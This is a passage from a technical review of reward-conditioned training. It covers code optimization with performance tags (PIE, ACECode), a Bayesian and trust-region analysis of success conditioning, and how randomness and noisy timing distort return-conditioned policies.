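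Varying the tag would also be a cleaner test because it needs only one model. The existing comparison uses models trained separately with different prompts, and the study reports a single figure for each, with no indication of how much it would vary if training were repeated. The improvement appears at both 7B and 13B, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

The test set is also less varied than its size suggests. *ECO* (Kim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) points out that more than 600 of the 978 test pairs come from just three problems. If tags raised the average speedup on 600 of these programs by 4 and made no difference on the rest, the overall average would rise by about 2.5, which is most of the 2.9 gain that the study found for the 13B model. The published averages can't rule out that most of the gain came from these three problems.

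Later researchers have built smaller and more balanced test sets from the same programs. Kim and colleagues allow at most ten programs per problem, which leaves 255. *MaxCode* (2026) uses 100, taking the slowest program for each problem, then the second slowest, and so on. Speedups on these sets aren't directly comparable with the original figures.

### The record against human programmers

The programmers in the test set sped up their own programs by an average factor of 3.66. The tagged 13B model beat this at Best@8, with a factor of 5.65, but not at Best@1, with 2.95.

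The study's best-known result comes from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model that had no tags. Its fastest programs gave an average speedup of 9.64, compared with 9.56 for the fastest human submissions. The model was fine-tuned on the best pairs and on 1,485 artificial ones. To make the artificial pairs, GPT-3.5 wrote new contest programs and a fine-tuned copy optimised them. The researchers kept the pairs with at least a fivefold speedup, and called the procedure self-play.

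This model wrote 40 programs for each test program, about 39,000 in all. For each problem, the researchers compared the model's fastest program with the fastest human one, drawn from 118,841 accepted submissions. The model's programs were faster by less than 1%.

Some of its speedups were also spurious. The researchers inspected 120 of its optimised programs by hand and found 10 whose speedup came from reserving less memory for arrays. Suppose a problem allows up to 100,000 numbers but no test uses more than 1,000. A program that reserves space for only 1,000 would pass every test and start faster, but could crash on a valid larger input. The margin over the human programs is so small that a few cases like this could determine which programs are ranked faster.

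In the same inspection, about 34% of the changes behind the genuine speedups were to the algorithm, 26% to how the program reads and writes data, and 21% to data structures. The rest were small clean-ups. The researchers didn't inspect the tagged models' programs this way, so it is unknown whether asking for 10/10 leads to more algorithm changes or more spurious speedups.

Because of the cost, the researchers did not train GPT-3.5 on the full set of pairs, the set they used with tags. Even when trained on only the best pairs and no artificial ones, GPT-3.5 had a Best@8 speedup of 6.74 and was correct on 95.40% of programs, well ahead of the tagged 13B model on both measures. At Best@1, the tagged model had a slightly higher speedup (2.95 versus 2.70) but was correct much less often.

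### Performance tags after PIE

*ACECode* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) used PIE's tags to train models that write Python programs from a description of the task, with no slow program to start from. The data was 8,520 human solutions to 797 tasks from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. The researchers timed the solutions, trained the models on tagged solutions to most of the tasks, and asked for 10/10 at test time. There are about eleven solutions per task, so 10/10 usually marks only the fastest one.

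They also fine-tuned the same models without tags, on one solution per task. In the table, "faster" is the share of tasks on which the fine-tuned model's program ran faster than the original model's, counting only tasks that both solved.

| Model | Correct, original | Correct, no tags | Correct, tags | Faster, no tags | Faster, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 41.94% | 30.95% | 40.88% | 47.1% | 62.3% |
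| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 44.44% | 42.06% | 44.61% | 56.7% | 56.1% |
| WaveCoder 6.7B | 42.86% | 41.26% | 42.41% | 48.1% | 59.7% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 49.21% | 50.00% | 52.46% | 60.8% | 58.3% |

All four tagged models produced correct programs more often than their untagged versions, the opposite of what happened in PIE. But the tagged models had also trained on about ten times as many solutions, which may account for the difference. On speed, the tagged version did clearly better for two of the models and slightly worse for the other two.

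Two tagged models were correct less often than the originals, by about 1 and 0.5 percentage points. Yang, Kang and colleagues emphasise these drops and see them as the same trade-off between speed and correctness as in PIE, but the test set has at most 160 tasks, so one or two tasks could explain them. Reinforcement learning beat tagging on both measures for all four models.

Later work on C++ has mostly used PIE's programs but not its tags. Yang, Lu and colleagues state that the PIE models in their comparison have no target speed tags. *Investigating Execution-Aware Language Models for Code Optimization* (2025) uses the 77,000 pairs to study whether models benefit from information about how a program runs. The original comparison, with two CodeLlama models from 2023, therefore appears to be the only one between tagged and untagged training on the same programs.

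Later methods have produced much larger speedups than the tagged models. *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search* (Anupam, Shypula and Bastani, 2025), two of whose authors also worked on PIE, describes one that uses no fine-tuning. A language model first describes the slow program's algorithm and data structures in words. The software then finds PIE training pairs with similar descriptions and shows them to the model one at a time as examples, and the model writes a new version after each. The fastest correct version becomes the starting point for the next round.

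With eight examples per round and four rounds, the model writes 32 programs for each input. The average speedup was 8.70 with Qwen3-Coder and 9.18 with DeepSeek 3.2. PIE's own example lookup, which compares code instead of descriptions and doesn't use rounds, reached 4.23 with Qwen3-Coder.

Advice about the specific program also helps. On their balanced test set, Kim and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini a diagnosis of what made each program slow, along with notes on how programmers had fixed similar problems. Its speedup over five attempts rose from 1.99 to 7.81. Yang, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-5 on its own had a speedup of 1.96, with 93.66% of its programs correct. When a model with only 1.5 billion parameters suggested strategies to GPT-5, the speedup rose to 4.82 and correctness to 97.95%.

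## What does the training objective make the model learn?

A perfectly trained reward-conditioned model gives each output a probability proportional to its frequency in the training data multiplied by its chance of earning the requested label. Asking for the top label therefore makes the best outputs more likely, but the model still produces common outputs that occasionally earn that label. Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this change in probabilities is the largest improvement available within a certain distance of the data distribution. Its size depends on how much the choice of output affects the chance of success.

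### Counting the programs under the top label

Suppose that programmers solve a task with one of three programs. Program A makes up 60% of the training data, B 30% and C 10%. A earns the top label 5% of the time, B 20% and C 90%. (The same program can earn different labels if the timings are noisy. The letters could also stand for three approaches, each covering many programs of different speeds.) A thousand training examples then contain:

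| Program | Examples | With the top label | Share of the top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 30 | 1/6 |
| B | 300 | 60 | 1/3 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 1/2 |
| All | 1,000 | 180 | 1 |

During training, the top label appears in front of 180 programs. The loss on these programs is lowest, at 1.01, when the model's probabilities match the shares in the last column. A model that wrote C 98% of the time, and A and B 1% each, would earn the top label 88% of the time. But its loss would be 2.31, because it gives very low probabilities to A and B, which make up half of the programs under the top label. Further training would lower this model's loss but make it earn the label less often.

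The table is a case of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an output y for a task x once we know its label ℓ:

p(y | x, ℓ) = p(y | x) × p(ℓ | x, y) / p(ℓ | x)

The first factor is the output's probability in the data, the second is the probability that the output gets the label, and the divisor is how common the label is for that task. For program C, this gives 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.18 = 0.5.

A model that copied the data without labels would earn the top label 18% of the time. A reward-conditioned model prompted with the top label would earn it 52.5% of the time (1/6 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.9). Always writing C would raise this to 90%.

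This calculation does not use the 820 examples with lower labels. A perfect model trained only on the 180 successes, as in filtered fine-tuning, would learn the same distribution. If the lower-labelled examples improve the result, they do so by helping an imperfect model generalise from limited data.

When timing is exact, as in PIE's simulator, a program either always earns the top label or never does. Conditioning on that label then removes the programs that don't earn it and leaves the relative proportions of the others unchanged. A perfect model would earn the top label every time, but it would not shift probability toward the fastest program within the band. In the earlier task of finding duplicates, the programs that take 0.02 and 0.03 seconds would remain equally likely.

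### The same rule at every token

A language model generates a program one token at a time, and Bayes' rule applies in the same way at each token. The model weights the token's probability in the data by the chance that a program continuing from there will earn the label.

Suppose that A and B share their opening line and C starts differently. The shared opening makes up 90% of the data, and 10% of the programs that start with it earn the top label. The probability of the shared opening under the top label is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.18 = 0.5. After that opening, the model writes B two thirds of the time and A one third, so the overall probabilities are again 1/3 for B and 1/6 for A.

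In reinforcement learning, the expected reward after a choice is the choice's value, and many algorithms train a separate network to estimate it. In reward-conditioned fine-tuning, the estimate is implicit in the model's probabilities. The label lowers the probability of the shared opening from 0.9 to 0.5, which multiplies it by 0.56. The opening's success rate divided by the average success rate (0.1/0.18) is also 0.56. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) describes outcome-conditioned training as reweighting the actions in the data by their values.

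These values depend on how the people or models in the data usually continued. If experts can turn an opening into an excellent program but most programmers who try it get it wrong, its value is low, and the top label may make the model less likely to write that opening.

### The best change within a fixed distance

For years it was unclear whether this procedure solves any optimisation problem, since it doesn't compute a policy gradient or explicitly estimate values. Russo's answer uses trust regions. A trust-region method looks for the policy with the largest estimated gain among those close to the current policy, because estimates based on the current policy's data become unreliable for policies further away. PPO approximates one such method, TRPO.

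The measure of distance in Russo's theorem is the chi-squared divergence. For a policy π and a data distribution p, it is

χ² = Σ p(y) × (π(y)/p(y) − 1)²

Each term is the squared relative change in an output's probability, weighted by its original probability. In the example, the top label lowers the probability of A by 72% and raises that of B by 11% and C by 400%. The distance is 0.6 × 0.522 + 0.3 × 0.012 + 0.1 × 16 = 1.917, and most of it comes from C.

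By the theorem, no policy at a distance of 1.917 or less succeeds more than 52.5% of the time. A policy that always writes C is at a distance of 9, far beyond that limit. Another policy at a distance of 1.917 reduces the probabilities of A and B by the same proportion and adds the difference to C. It writes C 51.5% of the time, slightly more often than the conditioned model, but succeeds only 51.2% of the time because it still writes A 32% of the time.

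The proof uses each output's relative advantage, which is how far its success rate lies above or below the average, as a fraction of the average. This is −0.72 for A, 0.11 for B and 4 for C. A policy's relative improvement is the sum, over all outputs, of the output's data probability times its relative change in probability times its relative advantage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is largest for a given distance when the relative changes are proportional to the relative advantages. Conditioning makes them equal. For example, C succeeds five times as often as the average, so it becomes five times as likely.

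It follows that three quantities are equal:

- The relative improvement is the gain in success divided by the original success rate: (0.525 − 0.18) / 0.18 = 1.917.
- The policy change is the chi-squared divergence, 1.917.
- The action-influence is the squared coefficient of variation of the success rates. Their standard deviation across the data is 0.249 and their mean is 0.18, and (0.249 / 0.18)² = 1.917.

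The size of the step therefore depends on the data, because the action-influence limits how far the policy can move. In TRPO, the trainer chooses that limit. If all three programs had the same chance of success, the action-influence would be zero and conditioning on the top label would not change the policy.

For a model that writes token by token, the equality holds at each point in the text when the improvement is measured for that one choice alone. When A and B share an opening, the action-influence is 1.78 at the first line and 0.5 after the shared opening. Russo also proved that the full improvement from any point onwards is at least as large as the action-influence at that point. In this example, the full improvement from the first line is larger, at 1.917.

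Adding up the action-influence along the successful programs, half of which pass through the second choice, gives 1.78 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.03. This slightly overestimates the improvement because the calculation assumes that the model reaches the second choice as often as the programmers did, 90% of the time. Under the top label, the model reaches it only half of the time.

Russo suggests using this total as a diagnostic because a trainer can compute it without generating or timing new programs. The trainer runs the original and conditioned models on held-out successful programs and compares their full next-token probabilities. If the total is small, the label has little effect and can't have brought much improvement. A large total is weaker evidence, because the equality assumes exact conditioning and a badly trained model can also differ a lot from its data.

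### Near ties and rare programs

One step of conditioning achieves very little when the choices are nearly equally good. Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. One lever pays out 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. The data contains equal numbers of pulls of each, so its overall success rate is 50%. Among the successful pulls, 49.5% used the first lever and 50.5% the second, so a model that imitates them succeeds 50.005% of the time. Always pulling the better lever would raise the success rate to 50.5%. Conditioning therefore achieves only 1% of the possible improvement, even when there is enough data to identify the better lever.

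The action-influence in this case is 0.0001. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeating the step on fresh data eventually leads to the best choice the original policy ever makes, but a trainer with a fixed archive gets only one step.

Conditioning also limits how much a policy can raise the probability of outputs that are rare in the data. Russo compares the chi-squared limit with a limit on the forward KL divergence, Σ π(y) × log(π(y)/p(y)), a more common measure of how far a policy has moved. If an output has a small probability δ in the data, a fixed chi-squared limit allows the policy to give it a probability of at most order √δ. A fixed forward KL limit allows order 1/log(1/δ), which shrinks much more slowly as δ falls. For example, if one programmer in a million writes a certain program, a chi-squared limit of 1 lets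 a policy write it about 0.1% of the time, whereas a KL limit of 1 allows about 9.5%.

Bayes' rule gives a simpler bound. An output's probability of earning a label is at most 1, so conditioning on that label can multiply the output's probability by at most 1 divided by the label's frequency. With ten equally common bands, the factor is at most ten, so the one-in-a-million program would appear at most once in 100,000 outputs on average, however fast it is.

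Dropping common outputs, however, adds little to the chi-squared divergence. Removing program A entirely would add only 0.6. Conditioning can therefore concentrate on a single output in one step, as long as that output was already common. TRPO uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, and that divergence from the data would be infinite for a policy that never wrote A.

### REINFORCE as conditioning on fresh data

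REINFORCE is a policy-gradient algorithm that Williams published in 1992. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, only successful outputs contribute to the update. Russo showed that when the data comes from the model itself, imitating successful outputs gives a gradient in the same direction as REINFORCE on the first step. The imitation gradient is larger by a factor of 1/(success rate), or 5.6 in the three-program example.

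REINFORCE then discards the old outputs and samples new ones from the updated model. Each step makes C more common, until the model writes almost nothing else. Success conditioning instead keeps training on the original outputs, so the model approaches the distribution 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and stays there. In this sense, REINFORCE is success conditioning in which the trainer samples new data from the model after every step.

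Keeping the original data helps when scoring takes a lot of compute, as it did for PIE. A policy-gradient method that reuses old outputs has to correct for changes in the model since it generated them. Success conditioning needs no such correction, because its target depends only on the original data.

However, the match with REINFORCE does not hold for PIE. People rather than CodeLlama wrote PIE's programs, so even the first training step was not a policy-gradient step.

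With many tasks, the trainer also has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose a model solves an easy task half of the time and a hard one 1% of the time. If every successful output counts equally, as in REINFORCE, training raises the average success rate. If the trainer first averages over the successes for each task, training raises the average logarithm of the success rate, as Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* This divides each task's update by its success rate, which multiplies the update by 2 for the easy task and 100 for the hard one. GRPO, an algorithm widely used to train reasoning models, falls in between, with factors of 2 and about 10.

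Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain success rate, since a sufficiently flexible model would end up solving every task with either. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the logarithm, which can be written as a sum over the chances of at least one success in one attempt, in two attempts, in three and so on. REINFORCE keeps only the first term of that sum. Models trained on a close approximation to the logarithm needed up to 20 times fewer attempts than GRPO-trained models to do equally well on maths problems. The two views are compatible, because objectives with the same optimum can still lead to different models when training ends before reaching it.

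### Exponential reweighting and KL penalties

Many other methods also multiply the data distribution by a weight that grows with the reward, but the weight is usually exponential:

π(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The temperature β sets how strongly the reward counts. Lowering it moves probability towards the highest-scoring outputs.

The same formula describes the goal of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the usual way to train language models on human preferences. The trainer maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the penalty is needed because, without it, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text. In practice, training without it has made models less fluent and more repetitive.

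*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that the exponential formula gives the optimal policy. The penalised objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the exponential distribution, so it is highest when the two are identical. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

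The methods can be compared on the three programs by using each program's chance of earning the top label as its reward:

| Method | A | B | C | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the data | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| Conditioning on the top label | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 50.7% | 29.5% | 19.8% | 26.2% |
| Exponential, β = 0.35 | 27.3% | 21.0% | 51.7% | 52.1% |
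| Exponential, β = 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 89.7% |

With β at 0.35, the exponential method succeeds about as often as conditioning but produces a different mix of programs. Conditioning gives B four times the weight of A because B is four times as likely to receive the label. The exponential method gives B only 1.5 times the weight of A because their rewards, 0.2 and 0.05, are both low. Conditioning therefore gives relatively less weight to outputs that almost never succeed.

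It also has no temperature, so the trainer can't ask for a stronger preference for C during training. A user can get one through contrast at generation time. If the contrast is with the unlabelled prediction, each program's probability is proportional to

p(y) × [p(y | top) / p(y)]ʷ

With w = 1, this is ordinary conditioning. With w = 2, the three programs would have probabilities of 1.6%, 12.7% and 85.7%, and the success rate would rise to 79.8%. Amin and colleagues based the advantage labels in their robot model on this formula.

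*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that reweighting the actions in the data produces a better policy whenever the weights are non-negative and increase with the advantage, as linear and exponential weights do. In the paper's control experiments, performance improved as the guidance weight w was raised, up to a point, and then broke down.

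One of their observations suggests that trained models don't condition exactly. They labelled an action "good" if its advantage was at least zero and "bad" otherwise. The weights are then 0 or 1, so in theory raising them to the power w should have had no effect. In practice, changing w could still improve performance.

Conditioning can be written as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows for labels that are written comments. The reward must be the logarithm of the probability of earning the label, with β = 1, so that exp(reward/β) equals that probability.

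This result is less informative than it may seem, because any policy that writes only outputs found in the data is the optimum of a KL-penalised problem for some choice of reward. Russo's theorem is stronger because the quantity being maximised is the success rate itself.

Kumar and colleagues justified reward-conditioned policies in a similar way in 2019. They looked for the policy with the highest return among those whose attempts and returns stay close to the data. The solution has exponential weights, which their method uses to shift the choice of target towards higher returns.

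### What the guarantee covers

Russo's theorem concerns a yes-or-no event, such as earning 10/10. It guarantees that the event becomes more likely, but not that programs get faster on average. When a label marks every reward above some threshold, the first can happen without the second. Brun and Sun study the same update for graded rewards, multiplying each action's probability by its expected reward, but conditioning on an outcome would not produce the resulting distribution.

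Eysenbach and colleagues describe a way around this for rewards between 0 and 1. The trainer labels each program "good" with a probability equal to its reward, and "bad" otherwise, so a program with a reward of 0.7 has a 70% chance of the label "good". The overall chance of a "good" label then equals the expected reward, and conditioning on that label raises the average reward.

The theorem also assumes that the model has learned the conditional distribution exactly. For imperfect models, Russo shows that if the loss on successful outputs exceeds the lowest possible loss by Δ, the success rate differs from that of exact conditioning by at most √(Δ/2). This simple bound holds for text because the model's own tokens fully determine what it sees next. In robotics, chance events can lead successful attempts through situations that the trained robot seldom reaches, which makes the bound looser.

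The bound is only useful if the fit is extremely close. An excess loss of 0.02 per program, which is less than 0.0001 per token for a 300-token program, still allows a difference of 10 percentage points. An excess of 0.01 per token adds up to 3 for the same program, which puts the bound above 100%, so it rules nothing out. The loss is also an average over all successful outputs that the data distribution could produce, so a low loss on the training examples isn't enough.

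The improvement is relative to the data distribution, which may differ from the model's outputs before training. In PIE, a perfectly trained model is guaranteed to earn the top tag more often than the human programmers did. This was a demanding standard for CodeLlama 13B. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* reports that, before fine-tuning, the model's first attempts were correct only 10% of the time and gave no measurable speedup.

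The same data could harm a stronger model. Suppose a model already writes C 80% of the time, and A and B 10% each, so it succeeds 74.5% of the time. Perfect training on the three-program data would lower its success rate under the top label to 52.5%.

A similar problem can arise when a model produces its own training data under several different requests. Conditioning improves on the average of all that data, but the model may already have done better than that average on the request that matters. In a simple two-task example, Eysenbach and colleagues found that pooling the data and then conditioning lowered the reward by 13%.

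In PIE, the prompt also contains the slow program, so the relevant distribution is over later submissions by programmers who wrote that program. Many slow programs probably have no later version in the top tenth. For these programs, Bayes' rule is undefined for the label 10/10, because it divides by the label's frequency, which is zero. As Luo and colleagues note, the training objective determines the model's behaviour only for labels that can occur with the given prompt. The model's output when asked for 10/10 on such a program depends on how it generalises from other programs.

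## Does the model copy good choices or lucky ones?

The model copies both. When a user asks for a high reward, the model imitates the attempts that earned one. Some of those attempts succeeded by chance, so repeating their choices may not earn the same reward. In games and robotics, chance can affect every step. It matters less in writing a program, where it mainly affects the timing.

### A gamble that sometimes pays as much as a sure thing

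Paster and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game that lasts one move. The safe move always pays 1. A gamble pays 1 half of the time and loses 6 otherwise, so it averages −2.5. A worse gamble averages −5 and never pays exactly 1. The data comes from a player who chooses at random, so 300 games look like this:

| Move | Games | Games that paid 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 100 | 1 |
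| Gamble | 100 | 50 | −2.5 |
| Worse gamble | 100 | 0 | −5 |

A third of the 150 games with a reward of 1 were gambles. A model that has learned this data perfectly will gamble a third of the time when asked for a reward of 1. Since gambles average −2.5, its average reward will be 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, whereas always making the safe move would give it 1. More data doesn't help, because gambles would still make up a third of the games with a reward of 1.

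The gamble lost half the time, but none of those losses appear under the label "reward: 1". Among the games with that label, the gamble looks as good as the safe move.

This doesn't contradict Russo's theorem, which guarantees only that the requested event becomes more likely. The chance of earning exactly 1 rises from 50% in the data to 83%. The average reward also rises, from −2.17 to −0.17.

Trained models behaved much as the calculation predicts. Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 recorded steps of this game, and its best average reward was −0.02. They also tested a short version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear in random places. The model won 57% of its games, and increasing the training data from 250,000 steps to 5 million made no difference.

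Paster and colleagues also proved when a model of this kind can reliably deliver what a user asks for. The label must contain no information about chance events beyond what the history already contains. For every step t, this means

p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, z)

where s is a situation, a is an action and z is the label. After a gamble, the probability of winning is 1/2 on the left-hand side and 1 on the right, so the label "reward: 1" fails the test.

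### When asking for a high return is safe

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out how far chance can pull a model below the return it was asked for. Their theorem covers tasks of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and assumes unlimited data and a perfectly trained model. It has three conditions:

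- **Return coverage:** from every starting situation, at least a fraction α of the recorded attempts earned the requested return.
- **Near-determinism:** at each step, the reward and the next situation differ from their usual values with a probability of at most ε.
- **A consistent conditioning function:** the function f gives the return to request in each situation, and the request falls by the amount of each reward received, as in Decision Transformer.

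If J(π_f) is the average return of the resulting policy, then

average of f(s₁) − J(π_f) ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where s₁ is the starting situation. For a suitable choice of f, the policy also falls short of the best possible one by at most ε × (1/α + 3) × H². If nothing is left to chance, ε is zero, and requesting the best achievable return gives an optimal policy, provided that some of the data reached that return.

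The term ε/α shows why rare labels are risky. Suppose a lucky event occurs in one attempt in a thousand. If one attempt in ten earns the label, lucky attempts can make up at most 1% of those with the label. If only one in a hundred earns it, they can make up as much as 10%.

The bound also grows quickly with the length of the task. For a ten-step task with ε at 0.0001, the bound on the shortfall is 0.12 out of a possible 10 if a tenth of the data reached the requested return. If only a thousandth did, the bound exceeds 10 and so guarantees nothing.

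In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' counterexamples, asking for the highest reward makes the model choose a much worse action. One action always gives a reward of 0.99. The other gives 1 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.01. Every recorded attempt that received 1 used the second action, so a model asked for 1 always chooses it. A user could avoid this by asking for 0.99, but would have to know to ask for that number.

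Sometimes no requested reward will make the model consistently choose the best action. Suppose a good lever gives a reward of 1 on 90% of pulls and a bad lever does so on 10%, but people pulled the bad lever nine times as often. In 1,000 pulls, each lever produced 90 rewards of 1. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore pulls each lever half the time and gets that reward on 50% of pulls, compared with 18% in the data and 90% if it always pulled the good lever. Requesting 0, the only other reward in the data, wouldn't help.

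Dynamic programming methods, which estimate the value of each action, don't need outcomes to be nearly deterministic. They would average the good lever's wins and losses and estimate its value at 0.9.

### Taking luck out of the label

One remedy is to label each attempt with the average return of attempts like it, instead of the return it happened to get. In the gambling game, every gamble would then have the label −2.5, whether it won or lost, and only the safe move would have the label 1.

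The difficulty is deciding which attempts are alike. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, trains a neural network to sort attempts into clusters. The clusters should help predict the player's actions but not help a second network predict what the environment did next. ESPER then averages the returns in each cluster and uses the averages as labels.

ESPER earned the maximum reward of 1 in the gambling game and won 81% of its games of 2048. CQL, a strong value-based method, also earned 1 but won only 70% of its games of 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent sometimes failed to block the rightmost column, and half of the training data came from a player that stacked pieces there, relying on the opponent not to block them. On a scale from −1 (always losing) to 1 (always winning), ESPER scored 0.99, a transformer trained on plain returns scored 0.8, and a simpler network scored 0.24.

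ESPER's drawback is a more complicated training procedure. It has to learn how the environment behaves, which may be hard. Its two networks are also trained against each other, so the results can depend on training settings and on which clusters happen to form.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) raise further objections to ESPER in *Dichotomy of Control*. ESPER doesn't account for randomness in the reward itself, and it can give the same label to two very different behaviours because their average returns are equal. They also found an error in the theory behind ESPER. An early draft by Paster and colleagues assumed that a label only needs to be independent of chance given the latest situation and action. The corrected guarantee requires independence given the whole history, and a policy that remembers it.

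Dichotomy of Control replaces the return with a learned code z that summarises what happens later in the attempt. Training pushes the code to satisfy two constraints at every step:

MI(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

MI stands for mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help to predict the other. The code must therefore not help to predict the next reward r or the next situation once the action is known. It can still describe which actions the player will take later. If the constraints hold and training is perfect, the average return predicted for a code is the return the policy will get.

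Codes have no obvious "highest" value to ask for, so the method needs a second network to propose codes and a third to estimate the average return of each. It then samples many codes and uses the one with the highest estimate. Enforcing the constraints requires another network. The method's main attraction was that it avoided estimating values, but this version estimates them and needs several additional networks.

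Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues tested Dichotomy of Control on the two-lever problem, using 1,000 recorded pulls and several sets of odds. It came close to the best possible result for every set, while return conditioning and filtered fine-tuning favored neither lever. In a game about crossing a slippery frozen lake, all three approaches did about equally well when the data was good, but Dichotomy of Control did better than the other two as the data got worse.

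According to *ExToken* (2026), the robot model *π*0.6* is trained in two stages. A value function first learns to estimate each action's advantage, and the policy is then trained on labels derived from these estimates. Because the value function learns from many attempts, a single lucky one has less influence on it. This method is also somewhat more complicated than using plain reward labels.

Russo analyses a simpler conversion, also described by Eysenbach and colleagues, which randomly labels each attempt a success with a probability equal to its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. An example from Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues shows how a model can copy lucky choices. One action always gives a reward of 10, while another gives 100 with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise. If the data contains both actions equally often, a model asked for 100 always takes the second and averages 1.

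Dividing each reward by 100 gives the probability of a success label, so the sure action gets the label 10% of the time. The gamble gets it only when it wins, which is 1% of the time. A model conditioned on success therefore takes the sure action 10 times out of 11 and earns an average reward of 9.2, compared with 5.5 in the data.

This method needs no extra networks. A winning gamble always gets the success label, so the method doesn't remove luck, but it counts each win only in proportion to how often it happens. It also weakens the signal. In this example, nine out of ten sure actions lose their label, and conditioning barely separates actions with similar average rewards.

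### Stricter thresholds help at first

Trainers usually mark an attempt as a success if its reward exceeds a threshold. Russo treats this as a proxy for the unbiased random label, and proves that

gain with the threshold label / gain with the unbiased label = √(Ĩ / I) × correlation

where the gain is the improvement in average reward from one choice. Ĩ and I are the action-influence under the threshold label and the unbiased one. The correlation is between how good each action looks under the two labels. A threshold can therefore help by separating the actions more sharply, as long as it still favours the right ones.

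Russo's example is a slot machine with 100 arms and rewards between 0 and 1. One arm reliably pays about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or close to 1. The data contains the same number of pulls of each arm.

The 99 volatile arms differ somewhat in shape, but giving them all the middle shape makes the effect easy to calculate. The last column of the table shows how often a model conditioned on success would pull the special arm.

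| Success means a reward above | Special arm succeeds | Volatile arm succeeds | Model pulls the special arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

The random player pulled the special arm 1% of the time, and conditioning on the unbiased label would raise this to 1.8%. A success threshold of 0.8 does considerably better because it excludes most of the volatile arms' rewards and few of the special arm's. With a threshold of 0.99, the special arm hardly ever counts as a success because its rewards are seldom much above 0.9. The model then pulls it less often than the random player did, so conditioning on success makes the policy worse.

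Asking for an exceptional result selects for volatile arms. With Russo's range of shapes, the most volatile arms exceed the strict threshold of 0.99 on about 14% of pulls and the steadiest on about 3%, although all of them average 0.5.

Narrowing the top reward band helps only until luck determines which attempts qualify. That point depends on how noisy the rewards are, so a threshold that works well on one task may do harm on another.

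Thresholds are less risky when the trainer applies them to an estimated average instead of a single outcome. Amin and colleagues adjusted the threshold for a "positive" advantage in their robot model and found this easier than turning up the guidance weight when the robot acts. High guidance weights can push the robot towards extreme movements.

### In text, luck comes from the scoring

Writing a token adds it to the text, so the model's choice fully determines its next situation. If the scoring is also deterministic, a program that earned 10/10 once would earn it every time, and ε is zero in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem. PIE's timings are deterministic because they come from a simulator. Tasks can still be chosen at random without affecting this result, because the model sees the task before it writes anything.

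Timings on real computers are less reliable. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* reports a test of 500 pairs of identical programs, timed with Hyperfine, a tool designed for precise timing. The true speedup was 1 for every pair, but the measured speedups averaged 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91. The average can exceed 1 because errors in a ratio don't cancel out. A program that seems twice as fast in one test and half as fast in another has an average speedup of 1.25.

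If a trainer sorted these 500 pairs into ten equal bands, 50 of them would be labeled 10/10 by luck alone. Training on these labels would do little harm, because labels unrelated to the programs don't teach the model to write differently. Luck becomes a problem when lucky programs share the top band with good ones.

Suppose a collection contains 900 rewrites that change nothing important and 100 that make the program about 2.5 times as fast. The trainer gives the top label to any rewrite that measures at least 1.9 times as fast. If 5% of the useless rewrites and 80% of the good ones pass, 45 useless rewrites and 80 good ones get the label. A model that learns the labeled data perfectly will produce a useless rewrite 36% of the time when asked for the top label.

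For programs, the remedy can be much simpler than ESPER because a trainer can run the same program again. If the label required a rewrite to pass two timings with independent errors, about 2 useless rewrites and 64 good ones would qualify, so only about 3% of those labelled would be useless. Averaging many runs instead would lose fewer good rewrites. The errors may not be independent, though, because a busy server can slow several runs in a row.

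Noise also differs between programs, which recreates the problem of the volatile arms. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents speed up whole applications, includes repeated timings of one optimised program and its original. The standard deviation between runs was 34% of the mean for the optimised program and 3.5% for the original. Short runs are easier to disturb, so timing only the slow original would underestimate the noise.

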